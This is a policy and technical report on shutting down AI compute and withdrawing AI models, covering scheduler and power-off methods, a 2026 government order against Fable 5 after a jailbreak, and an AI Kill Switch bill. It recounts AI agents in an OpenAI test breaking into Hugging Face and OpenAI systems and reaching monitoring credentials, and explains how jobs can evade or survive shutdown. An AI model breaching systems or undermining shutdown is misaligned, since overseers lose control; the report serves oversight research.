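The best-known recent cut-off took seven weeks from press report to announcement. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure for mass surveillance, storing and processing vast quantities of intercepted Palestinian phone calls (summarized in Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses*, 2025). Microsoft announced a review on August 15. On September 25, its president told employees that it had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defense ministry (Smith, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

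Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but did not cut off the whole ministry. It says it relied on its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and never looked at the customer's content, according to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* reports that the evidence included the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. An operator can evidently learn enough from its business records to act against a customer, at least when journalists have already reported what to look for.

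By then, cutting off access may have lost most of its benefit. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to AWS, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment.

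The review probably accounts for most of the delay, since disabling a subscription is routine. The case is weaker evidence about AI training, because Microsoft withdrew storage and software services that it ran itself, which is much simpler than reclaiming 1,500 bare-metal servers.

### How a customer carries on elsewhere

Unit 8200 needed somewhere to store its files. A company training a large model also needs thousands of GPUs on one fast network, which are harder to replace than storage. Customer A would have to find an operator with about 1,500 suitable servers free, and other customers have often booked such clusters years ahead. A cut-off could therefore delay A's training by months, even if A had saved a copy of everything.

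A company that only wants to run a finished model has more choice of operators. Copies of the model can work independently, so it can rent a few hundred GPUs from each of several operators. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the main difficulty with identity checks is that a customer refused by one provider can split its work among others or move to another jurisdiction. Heim and colleagues suggest that operators share information to catch customers who divide up their training runs. Operators could also share the names of customers they have cut off, though one operator's mistake might then shut a company out everywhere.

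Cutting off a customer is harder when it gets its access through a reseller. Google Cloud lets a reseller suspend a customer, but this only stops the customer from creating new virtual machines, and it can keep using the ones it has. At the reference site, if B sublets 1,000 of its GPUs to a company that is under an order, the operator has no account to close for that company. The operator can tell B to remove the company or, if B labels the company's jobs, stop those jobs itself. Otherwise it has to cut off B, including the 5,000 GPUs that B uses lawfully.

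A company that owns its servers has no rental account that a provider could close. If the servers are in someone else's building, the building's owner may be able to cut the power or the internet connection. If the company also owns the building, the regulator can only order the company to shut down the servers itself.

### Wrongful cut-offs and the case for speed

An operator can also cut off a customer by mistake. In April 2026 a Google Cloud customer complained on a company forum that Google had suspended its project because someone appeared to have hijacked it (*Urgent GCP project suspended for resource hijacking* (2026)). The suspension took the customer's application offline and blocked access to the logs and settings needed to find the stolen key, so the customer could not fix the problem as Google wanted. Tian (2025), in *Project suspended for alleged phishing*, reported that a business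 system was offline and that an appeal made on October 13 was still unanswered. Both accounts give only the customer's side, and neither customer had much leverage. Google says it answers most appeals within two business days.

If the operator cut off A by mistake for 48 hours, A would lose 576,000 GPU-hours, worth about $1.2 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. If A were also running a chatbot on those servers, the chatbot's users would lose access too.

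Cloud providers reduce this risk by warning customers first. Google emails the customer explaining what is wrong and how to fix it, and may suspend the project if the customer doesn't respond in time. Azure has a "warned" state, in which the customer cannot create anything new and may have its account disabled if it doesn't fix the cause. Heim and colleagues propose other intermediate measures, such as slowing a customer's access or reducing the number of GPUs it can use during an investigation.

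Giving notice works well for an unpaid bill but badly when the customer could use the time to copy out a dangerous model, which takes 11 minutes at the speed assumed above. The regulator can't undo that copy, and the customer can't recover its only data once it is deleted. This suggests blocking outgoing data at once, before giving notice, and deleting nothing until the customer has had a chance to appeal. Whether the GPUs should also stop immediately depends on the order. Pausing a training run does little harm if the customer saves its progress regularly, but immediately switching off a model that hospitals use could do more harm than waiting a day.

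Appealing to the operator is of little use if the operator is only obeying a government order. The customer needs to appeal to the body that issued the order, and that body needs the power to reverse it quickly. Heim and colleagues include appeals and corrective action in their proposal, and note that the US government would need new legal authority to make operators halt training runs. Restoring access can be slow even after a successful appeal. AWS may take up to 24 hours to reactivate a suspended account after its owner has paid, and if the operator of the reference site has already wiped customer A's 1,500 servers, A will have to reinstall its software on all of them.

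## Stopping running jobs and switching servers off

Closing a customer's account can leave the customer's programs running, so the operator has to stop them separately. The operator can signal a program to save its work and exit, cut the electricity to the building, or use a method between these extremes. The harsher methods depend less on the customer's software responding, but they stop more of other customers' work and are harder to undo.

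In the table, the times for schedulers assume default settings, and the others are rough estimates.

| Method | Typical speed | What else it stops | What the customer loses | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the job | Seconds | Nothing | Usually nothing | Resume the job |
| Cancel the job | Up to 30 seconds, longer if a program is stuck | Nothing | Work since the last save | Submit the job again |
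| Drain the servers in Slurm | Immediate for new jobs, up to months for running ones | Other new jobs on those servers | Nothing | Return the servers to service |
| Drain the servers in Kubernetes | About 30 seconds, longer if a rule blocks it | Nearly everything on those servers | Work since the last save | Return the servers to service |
| Remove GPU access | Seconds to minutes | All GPU programs on those servers | Work since the last save | Restore access and restart the programs |
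| Cut outside network links | Seconds to a minute | Chatbots, downloads, remote logins | Usually no saved data | Restore the links |
| Force servers off through the management controller | Seconds per server | Everything on those servers | Anything not saved to disk | Switch on remotely, then restart the software |
| Cut power to racks or the building | Immediate | Neighboring customers, network switches, perhaps cooling | Anything not saved to disk, possibly some hardware | Staff restore power in stages, over hours or longer |

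### Cancelling or suspending a job

Slurm and Kubernetes stop a job in two stages. They first signal its programs to exit, which gives them a chance to save their work. If a program is still running after a grace period, a second signal makes the operating system end it. The default grace period in Slurm is 30 seconds, according to its developer, SchedMD. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* gives the same default.

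The grace period can also be much longer. In Slurm, an operator can set it to as much as 18 hours. In Kubernetes, whoever writes a job's description chooses its grace period, so customer B could give its own jobs several hours to finish. The operator can override this by specifying a shorter period when it deletes the job.

A few programs keep running after the second signal, usually because they are stuck waiting for a network file system, according to a reply in SchedMD's support thread *Ticket 14265*. Slurm keeps trying to end the job for at least 60 seconds, then stops trying and assigns no new jobs to the server. The operator can set Slurm to run a custom program at that point, such as one that switches the server off, but Slurm runs none by default.

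A job can keep running after it disappears from the scheduler's list. If an operator forces Kubernetes to delete a job, Kubernetes removes it from the list without waiting for the server to confirm that it has stopped, so the job may still be running on a server that has lost contact. An operator can also miss jobs by setting filters that are too narrow. Slurm's cancel command can select jobs by user, queue and other properties, but it stops only those that match every condition. If the operator specifies both user B and one queue, B's jobs in other queues continue.

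If an order might be reversed within hours, the operator could suspend the job instead. Slurm then pauses the job's programs and leaves their data in the servers' memory, so they can continue from the same point. But a large training job may be unable to continue after a long pause, because its programs often treat a long gap in communication from another server as a failure.

Slurm mainly uses suspension for preemption, which means taking GPUs from one job to make room for a more urgent one. According to SchedMD's *Preemption*, the operator can instead have Slurm cancel the job or put it back in the queue. Preemption is off by default. If the operator turns it on without setting a grace period, the job may not have time to save before Slurm ends or requeues it. Requeuing is a poor way to carry out an order to stop a job, because the job will start again when GPUs become free.

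### Draining servers

Operators drain a server before repairs to keep new jobs off it. In Slurm, according to SchedMD, jobs already running on the server continue until they finish. For a training run, that could take months. Operators can end a job sooner by shortening its time limit. They can also mark the server as "down", which ends every job on it, including suspended ones. One command can do this to all the servers in a cluster or to a list of them, such as the 750 that B is using.

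In Kubernetes, draining a server also removes the jobs already on it (Kubernetes' *kubectl drain*), but the basic command often fails. Percona's *Drain Kubernetes Nodes… Wisely* reports that it usually needs at least two extra options, including one that skips system programs that run on every server.

B can also obstruct a drain without breaking into anything. A drain follows "disruption budgets", which limit how many copies of a service may be down at once. If B has set a budget that allows none, the drain stalls and the operator has to delete B's jobs directly. B can also mark a job as able to run on drained servers, and Kubernetes may then place it on one.

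Some drains end automatically. Slurm can return a server to service after a set number of seconds. CoreWeave's version of Slurm returns a server once it passes a hardware test, if the recorded reason for the drain contains a particular phrase (CoreWeave's *drain and undrain nodes*). These features are useful for maintenance, but if staff reuse their usual maintenance command to enforce an order, the servers could be running jobs again the same day.

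### Removing GPUs and cutting network links

The operator can also leave the servers on but stop new jobs from using their GPUs. In Slurm, the operator can do this by setting a server's GPU count to zero. The setting can disappear when Slurm restarts unless the operator also changes the configuration file.

Taking GPUs from a running job requires control of the server's operating system. The operator can end the programs that use the GPUs and then unload the driver, the software that lets programs use the GPUs. It can do this on B's servers, but on bare metal customer A could load the driver again.

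Cutting the links to the internet stops a chatbot at once, because no requests reach it, but not necessarily a training run.

If the cut also separates the servers from their scheduler, the scheduler may treat them as broken. Kubernetes jobs keep running when the program that manages them on each server stops, but after about five or six minutes Kubernetes starts moving the work to other servers, so the operator could have two copies of the job running. Kubernetes may also forcibly disconnect the old server's storage after six minutes, which can corrupt the data, according to Kubernetes' *Node Shutdowns*. This would be a serious problem if an investigator needed that data.

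### Switching servers off remotely

The next step is to switch servers off through their management controllers. Many of these controllers accept commands in Redfish, a standard that lets one program manage servers from different makers. Redfish has two main ways to switch a server off, which the server maker christmann defines as a graceful shutdown and an immediate one. NVIDIA's *Redfish Commands for Compute Tray* gives commands for both.

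A graceful shutdown works only if the operating system carries it out. On Lenovo's servers, the command works like pressing the power button, and the operating system may do something other than shut down, or do nothing (Lenovo's *POST*). Customer A could therefore set its 1,500 servers to ignore the command. A forced shutdown cuts the power without waiting for the operating system, so A can't block it that way.

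A server may still be on when its controller replies that it has accepted the command to switch it off. Lenovo's *post systems instance* advises waiting five seconds and then checking the power state. If the operator's software handled 100 servers at a time and took ten seconds per batch, including the check, it would need two and a half minutes for A's 1,500 servers and just over four minutes for the whole reference site. If 1% of the controllers did not respond, staff would have to disconnect 15 of A's servers by hand.

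The controller normally stays powered when the rest of the server is off, so the operator can switch the server back on. Slurm can also do this automatically. SchedMD says that if a server is off but Slurm lists it as idle, Slurm can assign it a job and power it up. The operator therefore needs to mark the servers as down in Slurm as well as switching them off.

Slurm has a command for powering down servers, with an option to force it, according to the manual Ubuntu publishes. The command relies on a program that the operator supplies to switch the servers off, and Slurm has none configured by default.

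### Cutting power to racks or the building

Circuit breakers work even if every controller and scheduler has failed. They also cut power to the network switches, storage and management controllers in the affected racks, so the operator cannot restart anything there remotely until staff restore it.

Disconnecting the building from the grid may not stop the servers, because large data centers normally have batteries and generators that take over during a power cut. To stop them, the operator has to open the breakers between the backup supply and the racks. Many data centers have an emergency power-off button that does this for a whole room, mainly to protect people from fire and electric shock.

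After breakers cut the power, staff have to restart the site in the right order, usually with cooling, network and storage before the GPU servers. Breakers are therefore most useful in an emergency, when intruders may have taken over the operator's software.

### What a 12,000-GPU training run loses

Suppose A is using all of its 12,000 GPUs to train one model. Its software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and everything else needed to continue training. If the operator forces the servers off, A loses only the work since the last checkpoint. If checkpoints are saved every 30 minutes, A loses at most 6,000 GPU-hours, worth about $12,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. If they are saved every three hours, it loses at most 36,000 GPU-hours, or $72,000. The average loss is half the maximum.

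Some developers also keep recent checkpoints in the servers' memory, which is faster than disk. Switching the servers off would erase those checkpoints, and A would have to go back to an older one.

A warning could reduce the loss further if the software has time to save a final checkpoint. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, a full checkpoint takes up about 4.9 terabytes, assuming 12 bytes per parameter. Saving it in 30 seconds requires a total write speed of about 160 gigabytes per second, or about 110 megabytes per second for each of A's 1,500 servers, which their own disks can easily manage. A shared storage system that handles 50 gigabytes per second would need more than a minute and a half. A regulator that wants to spare A this loss should ask how long its checkpoints take and set the grace period accordingly.

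A can also use checkpoints to continue the run elsewhere. Copying this checkpoint out over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 65 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for the finished model alone. If the order is meant to end the training run permanently, the operator has to block A's access to the checkpoints as well as stop the servers.

### Stopping part of a run

Most large training runs are synchronous. In each step, every group of GPUs works on its own share of the data. The groups then combine their results, and none can start the next step until all have finished. The model is usually too big for one server, so each server also holds a part that others need. If the operator switches off one of A's 1,500 servers, the other 1,499 soon have to wait, and the run normally stops with an error.

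A can then restart from a checkpoint without the missing server. If the operator switched off 150 servers, A could rearrange the job to run on the remaining 1,350, at roughly 90% of its previous speed. A company with spare servers could replace the missing ones and lose no speed. Switching off a fraction of the servers therefore interrupts the run only until A restarts it. By contrast, if the operator switches off a tenth of the servers that run a chatbot, the rest keep answering requests.

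This dependence could help an operator that has to stop one training run among several. In the earlier example, 500 of A's 1,500 servers were working on the prohibited run, and the operator did not know which. If it switched off one of the 500, the power draw of the other 499 should fall at about the same time, which the operator could see through the servers' management controllers. A server picked at random would have a one in three chance of belonging to the run. Switching off a server from another job would interrupt that job, so the operator would do better to ask A first.

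### The sudden drop in power

At an assumed 10 kilowatts per server, A's training run draws about 15 megawatts. If an idle server uses 2 kilowatts, cancelling the job cuts this to 3 megawatts within seconds. Stopping the job therefore removes most of the power draw, even if the operator leaves every server on.

Switching servers off gradually does not prevent a sudden drop in power consumption if the run is synchronous. When saving energy, Slurm powers down at most 60 servers a minute by default, which SchedMD says can prevent a large drop in consumption after a big job ends. At that rate, switching off A's 1,500 servers would take 25 minutes. But in a synchronous run, switching off the first 60 would halt the rest, and most of the load would disappear in the first minute. To spread the drop over several minutes, the operator would have to slow all the GPUs together before stopping the job,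 for instance by lowering their power limits in steps.

Electricity supply on a grid has to match demand from second to second. When a large load disappears, the frequency and the local voltage rise until power stations reduce their output. Losing 12 megawatts should have little effect on a large grid, though it could disrupt the site's own generators if they were supplying the power. An order against a leading developer could have a much larger effect. At the same power per GPU, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would draw about 2,000 megawatts, as much as two large nuclear reactors produce, although newer chips use less power for the same amount of computing. A regulator stopping that much work should warn the grid operators or stop the sites one at a time.

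Stopping the servers also affects the cooling equipment. Chillers that were removing 15 megawatts of heat suddenly have far less to remove, and may shut down or overcool the hall. Stopping the cooling before the servers is more dangerous, because servers at full load can overheat within minutes, and liquid-cooled ones even faster. The operator should keep pumps and fans running until the servers are off and have cooled down.

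### Jobs that escape or restart

A scheduler can cancel only the jobs submitted through it. If B's engineers can log in to a server directly, they can start a program there that never appears in Slurm's queue. The operator could write a script that looks for GPU programs with no matching job. Slurm can run such a script regularly on every server it can reach, but doesn't do so by default. The operator has no equivalent check on A's bare-metal servers, so it would have to switch them off to be sure that nothing is running.

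Schedulers also restart interrupted work automatically, because they cannot distinguish a deliberate shutdown from a server failure. If the operator switches off a server without cancelling its job, Slurm marks the server as down after about five minutes by default. Slurm can then requeue the job and run it on other servers, unless the user has turned this off. In Kubernetes, a customer can request a set number of copies of a program, and Kubernetes replaces any copy the operator deletes. The operator therefore has to delete the request before deleting the copies.

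For customer B, a safer order is to block new jobs, hold queued jobs, cancel running ones, and only then switch off the servers. The operator can hold a Slurm job by setting its priority to zero, and B cannot raise it without special privileges. For jobs that use Kubernetes storage, the operator must also make sure a server is fully off before telling Kubernetes to move its work. Red Hat's *Detach volumes after non-graceful node shutdown* warns that the files can otherwise become corrupted.

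All of this applies to only one cluster. If A runs its own software to move jobs between several data centers, that software may restart the training run at another site from the latest checkpoint. The operator of the reference site would see only that its own servers had stopped.

### Insecure management controllers

A management controller's software can have security flaws. An intruder who takes over the controller can switch the server off, or switch it back on after the operator has shut it down. A tool that lets one employee stop 2,500 servers is therefore an attractive target for saboteurs.

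Operators can reduce the risk by keeping the controllers on a separate network, updating their software and requiring two people to approve a shutdown of many servers, although the second approval slows the response to an emergency. A controller that an intruder has altered could also report that a server is off when it is on, so the operator should check its reports against readings from electricity meters on the racks, which the intruder would have to tamper with separately.

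### Shutting down a whole site

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* considers emergencies in which an AI system acts on its own against its operators' wishes or a criminal uses one for a large cyberattack. It describes shutting down AI systems as "relatively technically straightforward" if they are confined to data centers, and it rates monitoring and restriction at the data center level as technologically ready. The commands above support this assessment for a single server. Stopping a system that had spread to personal computers would be much harder and, according to the paper, might not be possible at all.

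The product manuals explain how one job or one server responds to a command, but they are weaker evidence about a whole site. An operator cannot use them to predict how many of its 2,500 controllers will fail to answer, or how much of the network must stay on to reach the rest. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that governments should build the ability to halt AI development before they need it, but it lists a suitable emergency response plan, for both governments and AI projects, as an open research question.

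An operator could answer some of these questions with a rehearsal. Stopping the whole reference site for six hours would lose 120,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $240,000 at $2 each, plus whatever the customers lose from the interruption. A rehearsal before the first customers move in would be cheaper, but the servers would have to be running a large test job, because the operator would learn little from idle servers about the drop in power or about jobs that restart.

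## Withdrawing one AI model wherever it runs

An order may apply to a single AI model and not to the rest of a company's work. A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. Switching off one cluster leaves copies running elsewhere, and closing a customer's account stops every model the customer runs, not just the one in the order. Withdrawing a single model requires knowing where all its copies are, and the company that owns the servers usually doesn't have that information.

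### What the operator and the developer know

Suppose customer A runs two chatbots on its 1,500 servers at the reference site and an order covers one of them. The operator can see that the servers are busy but not which weights are in the GPUs' memory. On customer B's managed cluster, the operator could see job and file names, but B can choose any names it likes. This is why Heim and colleagues reached a negative finding on whether a particular model can be stopped. The operator can pass the order on to A or switch off both chatbots.

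The developer knows which of its servers run the model, but other companies may also sell access to it. Anthropic, for example, offers its Fable 5 model on its own platform and through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. When a cloud company receives users' requests, the developer may need that company's help to block those requests. A regulator should send the order to the developer first, and also to any cloud company that sells the model.

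### The developer's steps

The developer first stops routing requests to the model. It can usually do this within minutes by removing the model from its model service, and it can then either return an error or send the requests to another model. This also cuts off most AI agents that use the model, because they carry out long tasks by calling it repeatedly. It may not cut off the developer's own staff, who often have other ways to reach the model.

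The next step is to shut down the serving copies, the groups of GPUs that answer requests. Until then the weights stay in memory, and anyone who can reach the servers directly can still use the model. The developer also has to cancel its standing request for copies, or they will restart automatically, as some other jobs do.

The developer then revokes access to the stored weights so that nobody can start new copies. It can remove the permissions that let staff and programs read the file, or encrypt the file and withhold the key. Destroying the key would immediately make every copy encrypted with it permanently unusable, so withholding it is better if the order might be reversed. Neither method affects a copy that someone has already decrypted.

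The last step, finding other copies, takes longest. These may include backups, checkpoints from training, compressed versions, and copies that the developer gave to cloud companies or outside testers. The developer can search its storage for files with the same digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint, so the search finds only exact copies. It would miss a version that a customer had fine-tuned (trained a little further for its own purposes).

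The order also has to specify which versions it covers. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable 5 with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 with fewer. An order covering only Fable 5 would have left the less restricted version in use.

### Published and stolen weights

These steps work only on copies that the developer or its partners control. Developers lose that control once they publish a model's weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Theft has the same effect, and a thief is likely to hide the copy.

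One of the reference site's 2,500 servers could run a copy of Llama 3 405B for a small group of users, and the operator would have no obvious reason to notice. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 405 gigabytes, and a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. Anyone who holds the weights can also leave out any safeguards that the developer runs as separate programs.

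A regulator could still ask websites to remove the file and cloud companies to stop offering the model. This would make the model harder to find and reduce how many people use it, but would not affect copies people have already downloaded. To stop those copies, the regulator would have to find the servers that run them.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, a model already in public use. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities.

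At 5:21pm Eastern Time on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. This included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening and left its other models running.

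Anthropic cut off its American users too because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A developer typically records a user's email address, payment method and internet address, none of which shows citizenship. Blocking users by location would have cut off Americans abroad and missed foreigners living in the United States. When a business builds a product on a model, the model's developer may not know who the product's users are.

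Anthropic restored access in stages. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations on June 26, two weeks after the order. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms first and said AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible.

Withdrawing the models completely was much faster than withdrawing them selectively. For a complete withdrawal, Anthropic only needed to know where the models were available, and it finished within hours. To cut off only foreign nationals, it would have needed information about each user that it had never collected. The first US organizations regained access after two weeks, but Anthropic was also negotiating with the government and improving its safeguards during that time, so the delay doesn't show how long the sorting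 takes. Still, the two weeks suggest that a list of approved organizations is easier to apply than a rule about individuals.

A regulator that wants a model withdrawn from only some users at short notice should define those users by something the developer already records, such as billing country. Otherwise, the developer must already have built the checks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls would require many people to show identity documents to use a chatbot.

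### Was the order justified and lawful?

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

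If those tests are right, the order achieved little, because a hacker could have switched to another company's model the same evening. Withdrawing one model is useful only if it can do something that others cannot. Mythos 5 is a better candidate for withdrawal, since Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein finds the government's use of export law plausible, but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, the government had no existing export category for model weights, because BIS had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created one.

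The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the order amounted to mandatory approval before release, which President Trump's executive order on AI had ruled out ten days earlier. That executive order called for a voluntary framework for sharing advanced models with the government. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published the framework in October, so it was unclear which models it covers. Other developers therefore have little guidance on what might lead to a similar order.

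### How OpenAI detected and responded to an incident in July 2026

A month after Anthropic received an order naming the models to withdraw, OpenAI had to discover for itself that its models were attacking another company. During an internal test of hacking skills, AI agents running on two OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the prototype was responsible for most of the activity.

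The dates below come mainly from OpenAI (2026), in its statement on the incident, and from its later technical report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts staff to unusual network activity. They trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 5 | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised service offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
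| July 11 to 13 | Agents are active on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detects and stops them. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its internal systems. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects this to the attack, informs Hugging Face and begins containment. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role. |
| By July 28 | OpenAI has deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. |

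OpenAI therefore detected the activity six days after Hugging Face had stopped it. Hugging Face did not know whose models were responsible when it disclosed the attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It had to defend itself without being able to ask the developer to shut the models down.

OpenAI's measures against the prototype correspond to the steps above. It stopped the model from running, encrypted the stored weights, and limited who could reach them. OpenAI could apparently have done all this in June, since the model was internal and had no customers. It did not act sooner because it failed to recognize how serious the activity was. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals could have led it to respond earlier, and that the leaders responsible did not understand in early July how the agents were communicating with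 one another.

The test also ran without the monitoring that OpenAI uses in its public products, which OpenAI says would have flagged the activity as unsafe. OpenAI had left this monitoring off to measure the models' full capabilities. A developer can measure full capabilities and still use a separate monitor that stops the run if an agent acts outside the test.

The agents must not be able to access that monitor. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the alerts that would lead someone to shut it down.

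### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to do so. The company would carry out the order itself. According to Anadolu Agency, DHS would have no shutdown mechanism of its own and no direct access to the company's servers.

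The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company if it offers an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must also have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is 50 million GPU-hours, which customer A would reach by running all its 12,000 GPUs for about 174 days. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. DHS would have to update these definitions every year.

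The bill requires four abilities and directs DHS to consider requiring several milder ones. The table compares them with the controls developers have today.

| Ability | Status in the bill | Existing control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model from answering requests | Required | Stop routing requests and shut down serving copies | Copies outside the developer's control |
| End users' access | Required | Remove the model from all accounts | Staff and testers may have other access |
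| Suspend an account, user or pattern of use | Required | Suspend accounts; use classifiers to block types of request | Users can open new accounts or use the model through another business's product |
| Shut the model down | Required | Stop every copy and lock the weights | Published or stolen weights |
| Slow the model, or reduce access or compute | DHS to consider | Limit requests or run fewer copies | Harmful requests may still get through |
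| Disable one capability | DHS to consider | Use classifiers to block related requests | Jailbreaks, and refusals of harmless requests |
| Switch to a backup or an earlier version | DHS to consider | Route requests to an older model | Customers' software may not work well with it |

To disable one capability in response to the June order, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Harmless programming requests are also blocked more often than before. Adding a classifier is much less disruptive than withdrawing the model, but Anthropic needed days or weeks to build this one, so a company might have to suspend the model in the meantime.

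### Emergency orders and penalties

DHS could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
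- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

DHS would have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the weights and the system's telemetry, notify users where practicable and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review. A company can preserve weights but make them unusable by encrypting them, as OpenAI did with its prototype.

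A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider the order, and DHS would have five days to decide. If DHS did not answer, the request would fail. The order would stay in force during this time, so a company that won on the last day could still lose a week of business. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Companies could be fined up to $2 million for each day they violate the law, or $20 million a day if they violate the emergency provisions. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, $20 million is about 15 days' revenue. A company that earns $10 billion a year from its model takes in about $27 million a day, so it might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to obey. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

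### Whether the bill would have applied in June or July

All four kinds of incident count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense because developers need to provoke bad behavior in tests without reporting each case to DHS as an emergency.

OpenAI's incident began in such a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had never released the prototype. DHS could argue that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of a controlled test, but the bill doesn't say what happens when a test gets out of control. Congress could fix this by applying the exclusion only while the system's effects stay inside the test environment.

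The bill probably would not have authorized the June order either. The government was concerned that people could misuse Fable 5, and a jailbreak that has caused no serious damage does not clearly fit any of the four kinds of incident. Even so, the sponsors say the bill addresses the problems behind both cases.

### The arguments over the bill

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act was drafted before the Hugging Face attack became public, so it cannot have been the knee-jerk reaction to a single incident that Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* calls it. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted its role. The incident probably brought the bill more attention.

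A stronger objection comes from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who told Reason that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law to stop a cyberattack immediately. The July incident supports this. The agents were active on Hugging Face's servers for about three days, but the bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If the bill had applied and OpenAI had counted from July 19, its report would have been due on August 3. The requirement to maintain a working shutdown could still help, because the company can use it without waiting for an order.

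Thierer also fears that companies would do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety. He adds that US law does not apply to Chinese systems, so the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage. Supporters of the bill think it would help American developers. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster and win more customers. Neither side offers much evidence. The largest developers can already withdraw their hosted models, so maintaining that ability should cost them little, though an unnecessary shutdown could cost far more.

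Thierer's most serious concern is that a government able to switch off an information service could use that power against a company it dislikes. The June order shows that the government may already be able to do this with an unpublished letter. The bill would at least require a covered incident, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a way to challenge the order in court. But it would not stop the government from using export law again, and it sets no end date for an emergency order. The Atlantic Council proposes that any emergency order to suspend a public model expire after 30 days unless the government renews it with new evidence, and that Congress receive written findings within 48 hours. Congress could easily add both rules to the bill.

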